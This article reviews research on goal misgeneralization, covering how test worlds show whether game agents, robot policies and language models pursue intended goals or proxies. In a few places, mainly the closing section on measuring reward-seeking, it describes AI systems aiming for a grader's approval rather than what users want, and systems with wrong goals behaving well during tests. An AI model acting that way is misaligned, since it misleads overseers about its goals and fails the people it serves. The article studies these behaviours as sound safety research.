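# Identifying an AI agent's goal with generated counterfactual test worlds

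## What does it mean to ask which goal an agent pursues?

An AI agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. For example, an agent might play a video game using the images on the screen, or move a robot arm using a camera. Designers usually train such a program rather than write out what it should do in every situation. After training, they know how well it does in situations like those it was trained on, but much less about which goal it will pursue in others. One way to find out is to build a test world in which different goals lead to different places, and watch where the agent goes.

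An agent's *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the usual way of training game-playing agents, designers write a *reward*, a formula that scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until it collects a high score. The *intended goal* is what the designers trained the agent to achieve. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that called for nearly the same behaviour during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze. If the cheese nearly always lies in the top-left corner during training, "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

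### A post office with a red door

In an invented example, designers train an agent to walk to the post office in simulated towns. The agent sees the street through a camera and earns one point when it enters the building. Every town has a new street plan, so memorising a route is useless. But in every town, the post office has the only red door and stands beside the only clock tower. After long training, the agent reaches the post office almost every time.

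The agent may have learned to seek the post office, the red door or the tower. The training record fits all three goals, because the agent takes the same walk to reach each one and earns the point at the end. Another million towns of the same kind would support all three equally.

Which goal the agent ends up with depends on things the score does not measure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two versions of a neural network can perform equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Which version training produces depends on what that kind of network learns most easily and partly on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they rest on simpler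 features. A patch of red is probably simpler to recognise than a post office. The paper draws a comparison with humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who tend to care more about food and love.

Better feedback would not settle which goal the agent pursues, since the feedback in these towns is already correct. In a related result, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee that a question-answering agent reports what it believes, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true can do just as well in training.

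A few exceptions in the training towns may not help much either. Suppose one post office in a thousand has a green door, and a red door hangs somewhere else in that town. An agent that follows red doors loses about 0.1% of its points, and training may never correct the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training for a high average score can produce a policy that follows the proxy if situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough.

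We can test these possible goals by changing the town. In the first test, the post office and its red door stay the same, but the clock tower moves to the far end of the main street. An agent that seeks the tower will walk to the far end, while one that seeks either the post office or the red door will still go to the post office. Arriving at the post office is therefore evidence against the tower, but it doesn't show whether the agent seeks the post office or the door. In a second test, the tower is in its usual place, but the post office has a green door and a bakery three streets away has a red one. If the agent walks to the bakery, that suggests its goal is the red door.

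An agent that reaches the post office in both towns may still not be seeking the post office as such. It might be heading for the place with the most familiar features. The post office keeps its red door in the first town and its tower in the second, so both times it has two familiar features and the alternative has one. A third town, in which the bakery has both the red door and the tower, would test for this, because an agent that follows familiar features would go to the bakery.

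Each of these towns is a *decorrelated test world*, which puts the intended goal and a suspected proxy in different places after they appeared together in training. Separating them does not guarantee a useful test, since an agent may pass the red door on its way to the post office. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore give a formal condition for worlds in which at least one of the best ways to pursue the proxy serves the intended goal badly.

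### Going to the wrong place and going nowhere

An agent in a changed town may not reach any of the candidate goals. It may instead circle a fountain or push against a wall until time runs out. A tester needs to distinguish this result from one where the agent walks straight to the bakery, because the two support different conclusions.

Shah and colleagues show both outcomes in the same agent, which moves through a 3D landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from run to run. During training, a scripted bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead used a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently around the course and collected repeated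 penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards.

The upside-down run is a *capability failure*, in which the agent does nothing effective in a new situation, so its behaviour shows no goal. The run behind the wrong bot is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal, in this case following its partner. The follower's competence made its score worse. It ended well below zero, whereas an agent that stands still or moves at random in this game usually scores 0 or 1.

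Langosco and colleagues, whose best-known example is a game agent that runs past the coin it was supposed to fetch, turn the distinction into a formal test. They take the agent's path through the new world and compare two explanations of it. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward, so that paths earning more of that reward are more probable. The other treats it as the output of a mere device, a fixed rule that optimizes nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy earns little of the intended reward and, on average over its paths,

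p_agent(path) > p_device(path).

Shah and colleagues add a requirement: the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new world. They count an agent as capable of a task if it could learn to do it well with little further tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. Suppose the post office is across a river that the agent has no idea how to cross, and the agent walks to a red door on the near bank. This may well be goal misgeneralization under the first definition, but not under the second, because the agent could not have reached the post office whatever its goal was. The second definition seems the safer guide for testing. It requires some evidence that the agent could have reached the post office before a tester infers anything about its goal from a walk to the bakery.

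### What the word "goal" commits anyone to

In this field, a goal is a pattern that predicts behaviour across situations. If an agent's goal is to reach the red door, an observer who moves the door should expect the agent to go to its new location. An agent can have a goal in this sense without having inner experience. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, whether or not machines have minds.

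The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that ascribing mental states such as goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this view by measuring how much better the hypothesis of a goal predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. For example, a mouse might have cheese either to its left or to its right and move towards it 80% of the time. Random guessing gives each move a probability of one half, which is a log-probability of −0.69 using natural logarithms. The best prediction from the hypothesis that the mouse pursues the cheese, with allowance for mistakes, gives the move towards it a probability of 80%, and its average log-probability is −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69,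 the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

In the original post-office towns, all three hypotheses predict the same steps, so this measure gives them the same score. Their scores can differ only in a town where they predict different steps.

It is not obvious that trained agents have stable patterns of this kind outside their training, where nothing has rewarded one choice over another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, checked this with 108 agents in small mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, and trained most of them afterwards on a second such object. Then they put two objects in the maze, many of them unfamiliar to the agent, and recorded over 100 runs which one it reached first. To see whether the choices hung together, they gave each object a score *s* for each agent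 and assumed that only the difference between scores matters:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The 24 objects form 276 pairs, so 24 scores, one per object, have to account for 276 sets of choices. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the rest. These agents behaved as if they had settled preferences, though only in a very simple eight-by-eight maze.

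Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such measurement is objective. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Part of their argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and running to the cheese is consistent with all three. Similarly, if every post office has a sign with an envelope on it, the post-office agent's goal may be to find the envelope sign, and none of the towns above tests this possibility.

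A tester can accept most of this. To choose between the post office and the red door, the tester needs only two descriptions that predict different walks, not the one true description of the agent's goal. But if the agent walks as one description predicts, that is evidence only against rival descriptions that predicted a different walk in that test world.

In principle, enough test worlds could identify an agent's goal completely, under strong assumptions that Arghal, Chen and colleagues list in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The agent would have to act optimally for its goal and carry that over perfectly to every new world, everything relevant would have to be observable, and the tester would have to be free to design the worlds. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They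 also raise a problem that no choice of test worlds removes: a system with the wrong goal may behave as intended during a test because good behaviour there happens to serve that goal.

### Typing a town into existence

In a programmed simulator, a designer sets each object's position, so moving the clock tower in a test town means entering new coordinates. The tester knows exactly what the world contains, but people have to build the streets, doors and tower first, and they have to repeat much of that work to simulate a hospital or a warehouse.

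A *promptable world generator* is a learned model that produces an interactive world from text or an image and responds to an agent's actions. For example, a tester can describe a town with a green-doored post office and a red-doored bakery, and the agent can start walking through it. The newest of these systems is Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, which opened to eligible subscribers on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). It accepts further prompts while the world is running, so a tester might try to change a door's color while the agent is walking. But the tester gives up the list of coordinates. Genie 4's predecessor, Genie 3, creates a world frame by frame from the description and the user's actions (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025), so the tower's location is set only by the images that show it and may not stay fixed.

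That makes a prompt a less reliable way to specify a test world than a coordinate. Google DeepMind lists among Genie 4's limits that details and objects can shift over time and that a session lasts around a minute. When Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, warned that generated worlds might not always follow their prompts closely. This can invalidate a test, because testers often need to request something unusual. If a generator has learned from material in which post offices nearly always have red doors, it may produce a red door when the tester asked for a green one. The agent's arrival at the post office then doesn't show whether it was seeking the post office or the red door.

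So we need to find out how well tests in such worlds reveal proxy goals, and which suspicions can't be tested because the generator's worlds don't separate the relevant features.

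## What did the first tests that separated a goal from its proxy find?

The first tests that separated a goal from its proxy used programmed games, in which a researcher can put an object wherever the test requires it. Langosco and colleagues, who published the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, took their games from Procgen, a collection of simple arcade games that generates its levels by algorithm. Their agents saw only pixels and usually trained on 100,000 levels. With that much variety, the agents had to learn general skills, such as getting past obstacles they had never met. But they couldn't learn which feature of a level mattered, because in most of the games the goal coincided with the same proxy in every training level.

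### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the run and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random reachable place. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

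A count of missed coins is hard to interpret alone, since an agent that runs right will sometimes bump into a coin in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. If an agent collects visible coins no more often than invisible ones, it is collecting them by accident. This baseline also fills a gap in the paper's formal definition, which requires a low score in the new world but doesn't define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. In CoinRun, a natural standard is the score of an agent that ignores the coin.

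In the original experiment, agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than the baseline predicted, so seeing the coin may have influenced them somewhat. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and averaged over ten training runs, they found almost identical scores with visible and invisible coins.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show that the raw count of coins collected in *CoinRun* can misleadingly suggest partial success. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a simple program that chose at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. An invisible coin is a better control because it compares the agent with itself and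 so holds its skill constant.

Armstrong and colleagues also watched individual runs. In one, the standard agent repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They then used their company's proprietary method, which required a human to choose once between two candidate goals, to produce an agent that seeks the coin. In the same situation, this agent turned back and collected the coin. It succeeded 71.70% of the time across the test levels after only 100,000 steps of practice towards the chosen goal, compared with the 200 million steps used to train the standard agent. This suggests that the standard agent already had most of the skills it needed, and Shah and colleagues' definition requires such evidence of capability.

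When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably in the test, and more randomization helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

### To the wall or through it

Running past the coin is evidence against the goal "reach the coin", but it fits at least two other goals. In training, the coin lay beside a tall wall at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent could have learned to go to the wall or to move right.

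Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's network as well as its behaviour. Their training method adjusts a network with two outputs. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to judge the actor's moves. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, so the critic had apparently learned to assign value to the wall.

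To find out whether the actor had learned the same thing, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. Here the remaining goals predict different behaviour:

| Possible goal | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall permeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
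| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Passes through and keeps going |
| *What the agent did* | *Ran to the end* | *Generally ran to the end* | *Passed through and kept going* |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept moving right. The actor behaved as if its goal were to move right, while the critic gave its highest value to being at the wall. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

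The agent started on the left in every level, so it might have learned to get as far as possible from its starting point rather than to move right. A level that starts at the right-hand end, with open ground to the left, would separate these two goals. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives could explain what their agents did. Each test gave evidence against only one goal, the coin when the coin was moved and the wall when the wall was opened. A tester who had stopped after moving the coin could reasonably have reported that the agent was seeking the wall.

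### A corner, a colour and a supply of keys

In another game, the agent is a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right corner during training. When they put it somewhere random in the test, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who later used a similar maze to study rare exceptions in training, trace the idea for the maze to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in 2019.

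They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. This made the corner an imperfect proxy for the cheese. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. A little variation had been enough in CoinRun, so no fixed amount seems to make a training set safe.

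The *Keys and Chests* game tests a different kind of proxy, a useful means that can become an end. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses one to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and it made sense to collect them all. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, in the top-right corner of the screen. Changing the ratio was enough to separate the goal from the proxy without moving any object, because keys were no longer scarce.

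Another maze experiment tested whether the agent followed color or shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places, so location was no help. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. It seemed to have learned to look for yellow things rather than lines.

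Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result by training over 1,000 agents. They first examined how the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. This made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so some of the apparent preference for yellow might have been a preference for whichever object was still visible.

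They removed this problem by drawing new objects in pure colours and using small mazes without dead ends. Their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training, and most of these also preferred the gem. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents chose the line. If the agents had simply been seeking yellow, this change shouldn't have mattered, since neither line is yellow.

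The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colour. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and all three work equally well in training. If it relies on the green grid, a red line on a black background is invisible to it but a yellow gem shows up clearly, so it will go to the gem whatever it has learned about shapes. Consistent with this, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

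For some of these agents, the choice between a yellow gem and a red line was closer to a choice between an object they could detect and one they couldn't, though a tester would naturally describe it as colour against shape. The tester's list of possible goals has to include features that the agent can detect but people are unlikely to think of, such as "bright in the green grid".

Chance also determined which grid an agent came to rely on. With black backgrounds, the 100 agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. In a separate batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Retraining with the same code may therefore produce an agent with a different goal, so a test result applies to the agent tested.

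Ramanauskas and Şimşek's control for accidents is also worth copying. They put an invisible object in the maze and found that an agent heading for the yellow line stepped on it about 20% of the time. So in their mazes, even an agent with a complete preference for one object would choose it in only about 80% of runs.

In Brown and Young's small mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour when agents chose between unfamiliar objects, and a cross was the most influential shape, so agents don't favour colour as a general rule. After a second stage of training that rewarded only a new object, agents still valued features of the object from the first stage, even if the new object didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. A tester who looks for proxies only in the last stage of training could miss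 a goal that the agent picked up earlier.

### Proxies that come apart without a tester

Langosco and colleagues had to build a new kind of level for each test. Shah and colleagues found cases in which the goal and its proxy separate just because an agent runs for longer. In their *Monster Gridworld*, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The researchers trained some agents on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around and shields were worth having, and then let these agents run for 200 steps.

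By then the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, so the shields were no longer useful. The agents kept collecting them anyway and got fewer apples as a result, though they didn't pursue shields as single-mindedly as they could have. Their behaviour was between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced the monster-free period and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. The short-run agents were rewarded for collecting apples and never for picking up shields, so their training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but they lost very little reward by ignoring it.

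In *Tree Gridworld*, an agent earns a point for each tree it cuts down, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. The agent learns continuously, without resets. While it was unskilled, getting better at chopping always earned it more points, so chopping quickly and chopping sustainably required the same improvements. The two goals separated once the agent became skilled enough to clear nearly all the trees. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers allowed regrowth to stop completely, the agent drove the trees extinct.

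Shah and colleagues applied the same logic to a language model, Gopher. They gave it ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 by first asking for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Given an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, Gopher tended to ask a pointless question like "What's 6?" before it answered. It acted as if its task were to ask the user at least one question. The ten examples were consistent both with that task and with asking only for missing information.

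These cases show that agents can learn proxies, but as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the team designed many of the cases to produce the failure. Langosco and colleagues' games have the same limitation. The agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres is better evidence of frequency, since another team had built it for a different purpose.

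### Inside the maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) retested one of Langosco and colleagues' mice and found that it did not always head for the corner. This mouse had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region, where it had to choose at some junction between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, but the mice trained with the cheese in the corner square, or in the two-by-two region around it, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area.

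A statistical model that used only three distances predicted the mouse's choices with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the top-right corner or a short walk from the junction. Straight-line distance from the junction still mattered after the researchers accounted for the length of the walk, even though the mouse could see the whole maze, including any walls that made nearby cheese a long walk away. A tester who used mazes with the cheese close by would have concluded that this mouse had learned the intended goal, while one who used distant cheese might have concluded that it hadn't.

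In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. In its longer online account, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team says they had expected to find those two goals and so dismissed runs that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the mouse's goals were richer than a mixture of the two. The same mistake is easy to make in any test with two labelled destinations.

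Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of numbers, and in 11 of them the high values followed the cheese as the researchers moved it around the maze. To test whether these 11 grids affect the mouse's moves, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers from a different maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the junction in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The grids therefore seem to affect the mouse's choices mainly by representing the cheese's position.

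The researchers could also redirect the mouse without retraining the network, by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. The mouse then often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This shows that the network contains a representation of the cheese's location that steers the mouse, which watching the mouse's path couldn't show. But the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit did. Other parts of the network, which the researchers hadn't identified, probably track the cheese too.

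## Do recent robot policies and language-model agents follow proxies too?

The game agents were small networks, each trained from scratch on one game. Many recent robot policies build on large models that have already learned to connect images with words. A policy that can recognise a tin of soup might seem less likely to learn to follow a proxy for it.

A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The instruction sets the intended goal, so a tester can separate the goal from a proxy by changing the instruction or by moving an object. Three studies from 2026 did this, and in all three the policies often repeated what they had done in training, even when the instruction or the camera image called for something else. A fourth study tested language models, which can follow a different kind of proxy, the grade that a program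 gives their work.

### Seeking a thing or repeating a movement

A robot arm that reaches for the wrong thing may be pursuing a proxy goal, or it may be repeating a *habitual movement*. A familiar scene, word or posture triggers such a movement, which stays much the same even if the usual target has moved. For example, if an arm learned to pick up a tin that always stood on the left of the table and still reaches left after the tin has moved, it may be seeking that spot or repeating the learned movement.

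An agent with a proxy goal adjusts its movements to reach the proxy. Langosco and colleagues' mouse had the corner as a goal, because it reached the corner in mazes it had never seen, each of which required a new route. A robot arm that always starts from the same posture over the same table could reach the left-hand spot by repeating one stored movement, so reaching the spot doesn't show that it is the arm's goal.

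To tell whether a robot arm is pursuing a proxy or repeating a habitual movement, a tester can move the suspected proxy and see whether the arm follows it. If the suspected proxy is a place, the tester can instead start the arm somewhere else or put an obstacle in its way. A purely habitual movement is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization, but it can look competent if an object happens to be where the gripper closes.

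### When the scene is enough

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first tested whether three robot policies need the language instruction. The policies had already been trained on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and were tested on the same set. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still averaged a 69.1% success rate, down from 97.1%, and π0.5 averaged 51.7%, down from 96.9%. The older π0 depended on the instruction much more, and its success rate fell from 94.2% to 18.5%.

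In much of LIBERO, the scene alone is enough to identify the task the policy was trained on there. The exception is a group of ten tasks that share one scene. Without the instruction, no policy scored above 10.2% on these tasks, about what it would get by always attempting the same one.

Next, the researchers gave new instructions in familiar scenes, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background. They ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object or the one from the scene's training task. On average, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of runs and the trained object in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%. It completed the training task in 60.9% of runs.

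A policy might also fail because it lacks the skill for the new task. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the trained object from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions. Averaged over the three policies, the rate of touching the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. So in many of the failed runs, the policy probably had the skill to follow the instruction, but the trained object distracted it.

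This suggests more than a habitual movement, which would have continued to the empty spot. But with the trained object gone, π0 touched the requested object in 92.7% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in only 31.9%, so OpenVLA-OFT's failures also had another cause.

The team also trained π0.5 on a real arm. For each scene, they used 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each of two others. They varied the objects' positions at random and ran each instruction ten times. When told to pick up the mustard, the arm took the tape, its main training target in that scene, in three of ten trials. With three identical cups, it went for the middle one, again its main training target, in eight of ten trials when told "left" and in seven of ten when told "right". The tape's position varied, so a single stored movement probably doesn't explain those three grasps. They are evidence of a proxy goal, "get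 the tape", though three trials are very few.

### Crossing colour with position

A tester can separate an object's colour from its position by putting each colour in each position. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this in a simulated coffee-making task, where a robot arm has to grasp either a red object or a blue one, with one at the top and the other at the bottom.

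The design crosses two arrangements of the objects with two kinds of instruction. In training, colour instructions came with the red object at the bottom, and position instructions with the other arrangement. The test swapped these pairings. Training had included reaching to both positions, so the test required no new movements. Choosing at random would be correct half the time.

| Instruction | Correct object's position in the test | Being-H0.5 | GR00T-N1.6 | π0.5 |
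|---|---|---|---|---|
| "top" | Top | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| "bottom" | Bottom | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| "red" | Top | 95% | 5% | 70% |
| "blue" | Bottom | 45% | 5% | 35% |

The scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 trials per instruction. If so, 45% can't be distinguished from guessing, but the gap between 30% and 100% is far too large to be due to chance.

Being-H0.5's errors depend mainly on where the correct object is, not on whether the instruction uses a position word or a colour word. Its average score is 97.5% when the correct object is at the top and 37.5% when it is at the bottom, but 65% on position words and 70% on colour words. A tester who used only "top" and "red" would conclude that it follows both kinds of word, because the correct object was at the top for both instructions.

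Assuming Being-H0.5 always grasped one of the two objects, it took the upper one in 80% of trials. The instruction still had some effect. Changing "top" to "bottom" reduced grasps of the upper object from 100% to 70%, and changing "red" to "blue" reduced them from 95% to 55%.

GR00T-N1.6 followed every position instruction correctly but got the colour instructions wrong 95% of the time. A policy that couldn't tell the colours apart would be right about half the time, so the colour words must have reliably affected its behaviour. In training, "red" had always required a downward movement, and the policy still moved down when the red object was at the top, so the word seems to trigger a habitual movement.

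Being-H0.5's bias is harder to classify because seeking the upper object and repeating an upward movement lead to the same grasps in this setup. Starting the arm above both objects would distinguish these two explanations.

The same researchers found clearer habits in sequences of actions. They trained policies to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, the three policies succeeded in 0% to 15% of trials and tended to start with the burger.

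Researchers trained π0.5 on a real arm with 100 demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. In the longer task, it learned to pack a lemon and then a mangosteen. When the mangosteen was missing, the arm packed the lemon and then grasped at the empty air where the mangosteen used to be. The results table gives a typical outcome for each arrangement, not a success rate. Still, we would expect a habitual movement to produce this grasp, and a goal of reaching a visible object can't explain it.

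### When the instruction leads to an old location

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. They found that an instruction can send the arm to an object's old location even though the camera shows the object elsewhere, which is nearly the reverse of vision overriding language.

In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object and kept the instruction the same. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 runs and never closed it on the requested object. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old location in 121 of 200 runs and to the requested object in 42.

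Either the familiar scene or the object's name could have caused this. So in the second test, the researchers kept a familiar scene but requested a different object in it, one placed away from its training location. There were now three possible destinations: the location for the scene's usual task, the requested object's training location, and its actual location.

| Policy | Runs | Scene's usual location | Requested object's training location | Requested object | Elsewhere |
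|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three policies mostly acted according to the scene. The three π policies mostly responded to the instruction, but they moved to a location they had learned to associate with the object's name. Only two of the 1,000 runs led to the requested object.

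Both shortcuts can be real because the scene, the object's name and its visible position all led to the same grasp in training, so a policy could rely on any mixture of the three. Which cue a policy follows most depends on the policy and the test. π0.5 usually went to the scene's trained object in Fang and colleagues' tests but followed the name in this one. This is probably because many of the instructions in Fang and colleagues' tests named objects that had never been targets in training. Those names weren't associated with an old location, so the scene was the strongest familiar cue.

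A remedy for one shortcut can make another worse. Fang and colleagues amplify the difference between the movements a policy predicts with and without the instruction. In their tests, this raised π0.5's rate of touching the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. When Zhang and colleagues applied this method to objects that had moved, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 runs, down from 21. Most of the grasps landed on the butter, which was where the soup had been.

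The researchers also examined the inside of π0.5 to see why it reached the moved object only some of the time. The instruction can affect the arm's movement indirectly, by changing how the network processes the image, or directly. They blocked each route in turn over 200 runs of the first test, not counting grasps of objects that had moved to another object's training location. With neither route blocked, the arm reached the moved object 29 times. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

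So π0.5 could use the image to find the object, but the direct effect of the words often overrode the image. The separation is imperfect because some information about the instruction also reaches the arm in other ways. With every object in its usual place, the arm reached its target in 199 of 200 runs even without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict.

The team then strengthened the effect of the image route and removed the effect of the direct route, without retraining the policy. This raised π0.5's success rate on a larger set of moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. π0.5 already had much of the required skill, as did the coin agent that needed little further practice.

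Most of this evidence points to a habitual movement rather than a proxy goal. In another test, π0 reached 42.5% of targets that had moved less than 20 centimetres and none that had moved further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy may use the camera image to adjust a movement near its end, but not to redirect it. But these tests never required the arm to find a new route to an old location, so they can't rule out that the location itself had become a goal. π0.5 tends to move towards the old location, but it also has a weaker tendency to seek the named object, which is the intended goal.

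### Moving a belief instead of a landmark

Language models can also learn a proxy that coincides with the intended goal throughout training. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* often scores a model's answers. If the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency to aim for the grader's approval *reward-seeking* and compares it to the agent that ran right instead of collecting the coin.

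Placing the coin randomly during training largely fixed that agent. More varied training may not help here, though, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments loses no reward by acting on those predictions.

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies of it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both sets describe only the preferences, not how AI models respond to them. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

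Let *R* be the share of answers that use list comprehensions. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = logit *R*(grader prefers them, users don't) − logit *R*(users prefer them, grader doesn't),

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Describing both preferences is essential. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it, so the two goals stayed together.

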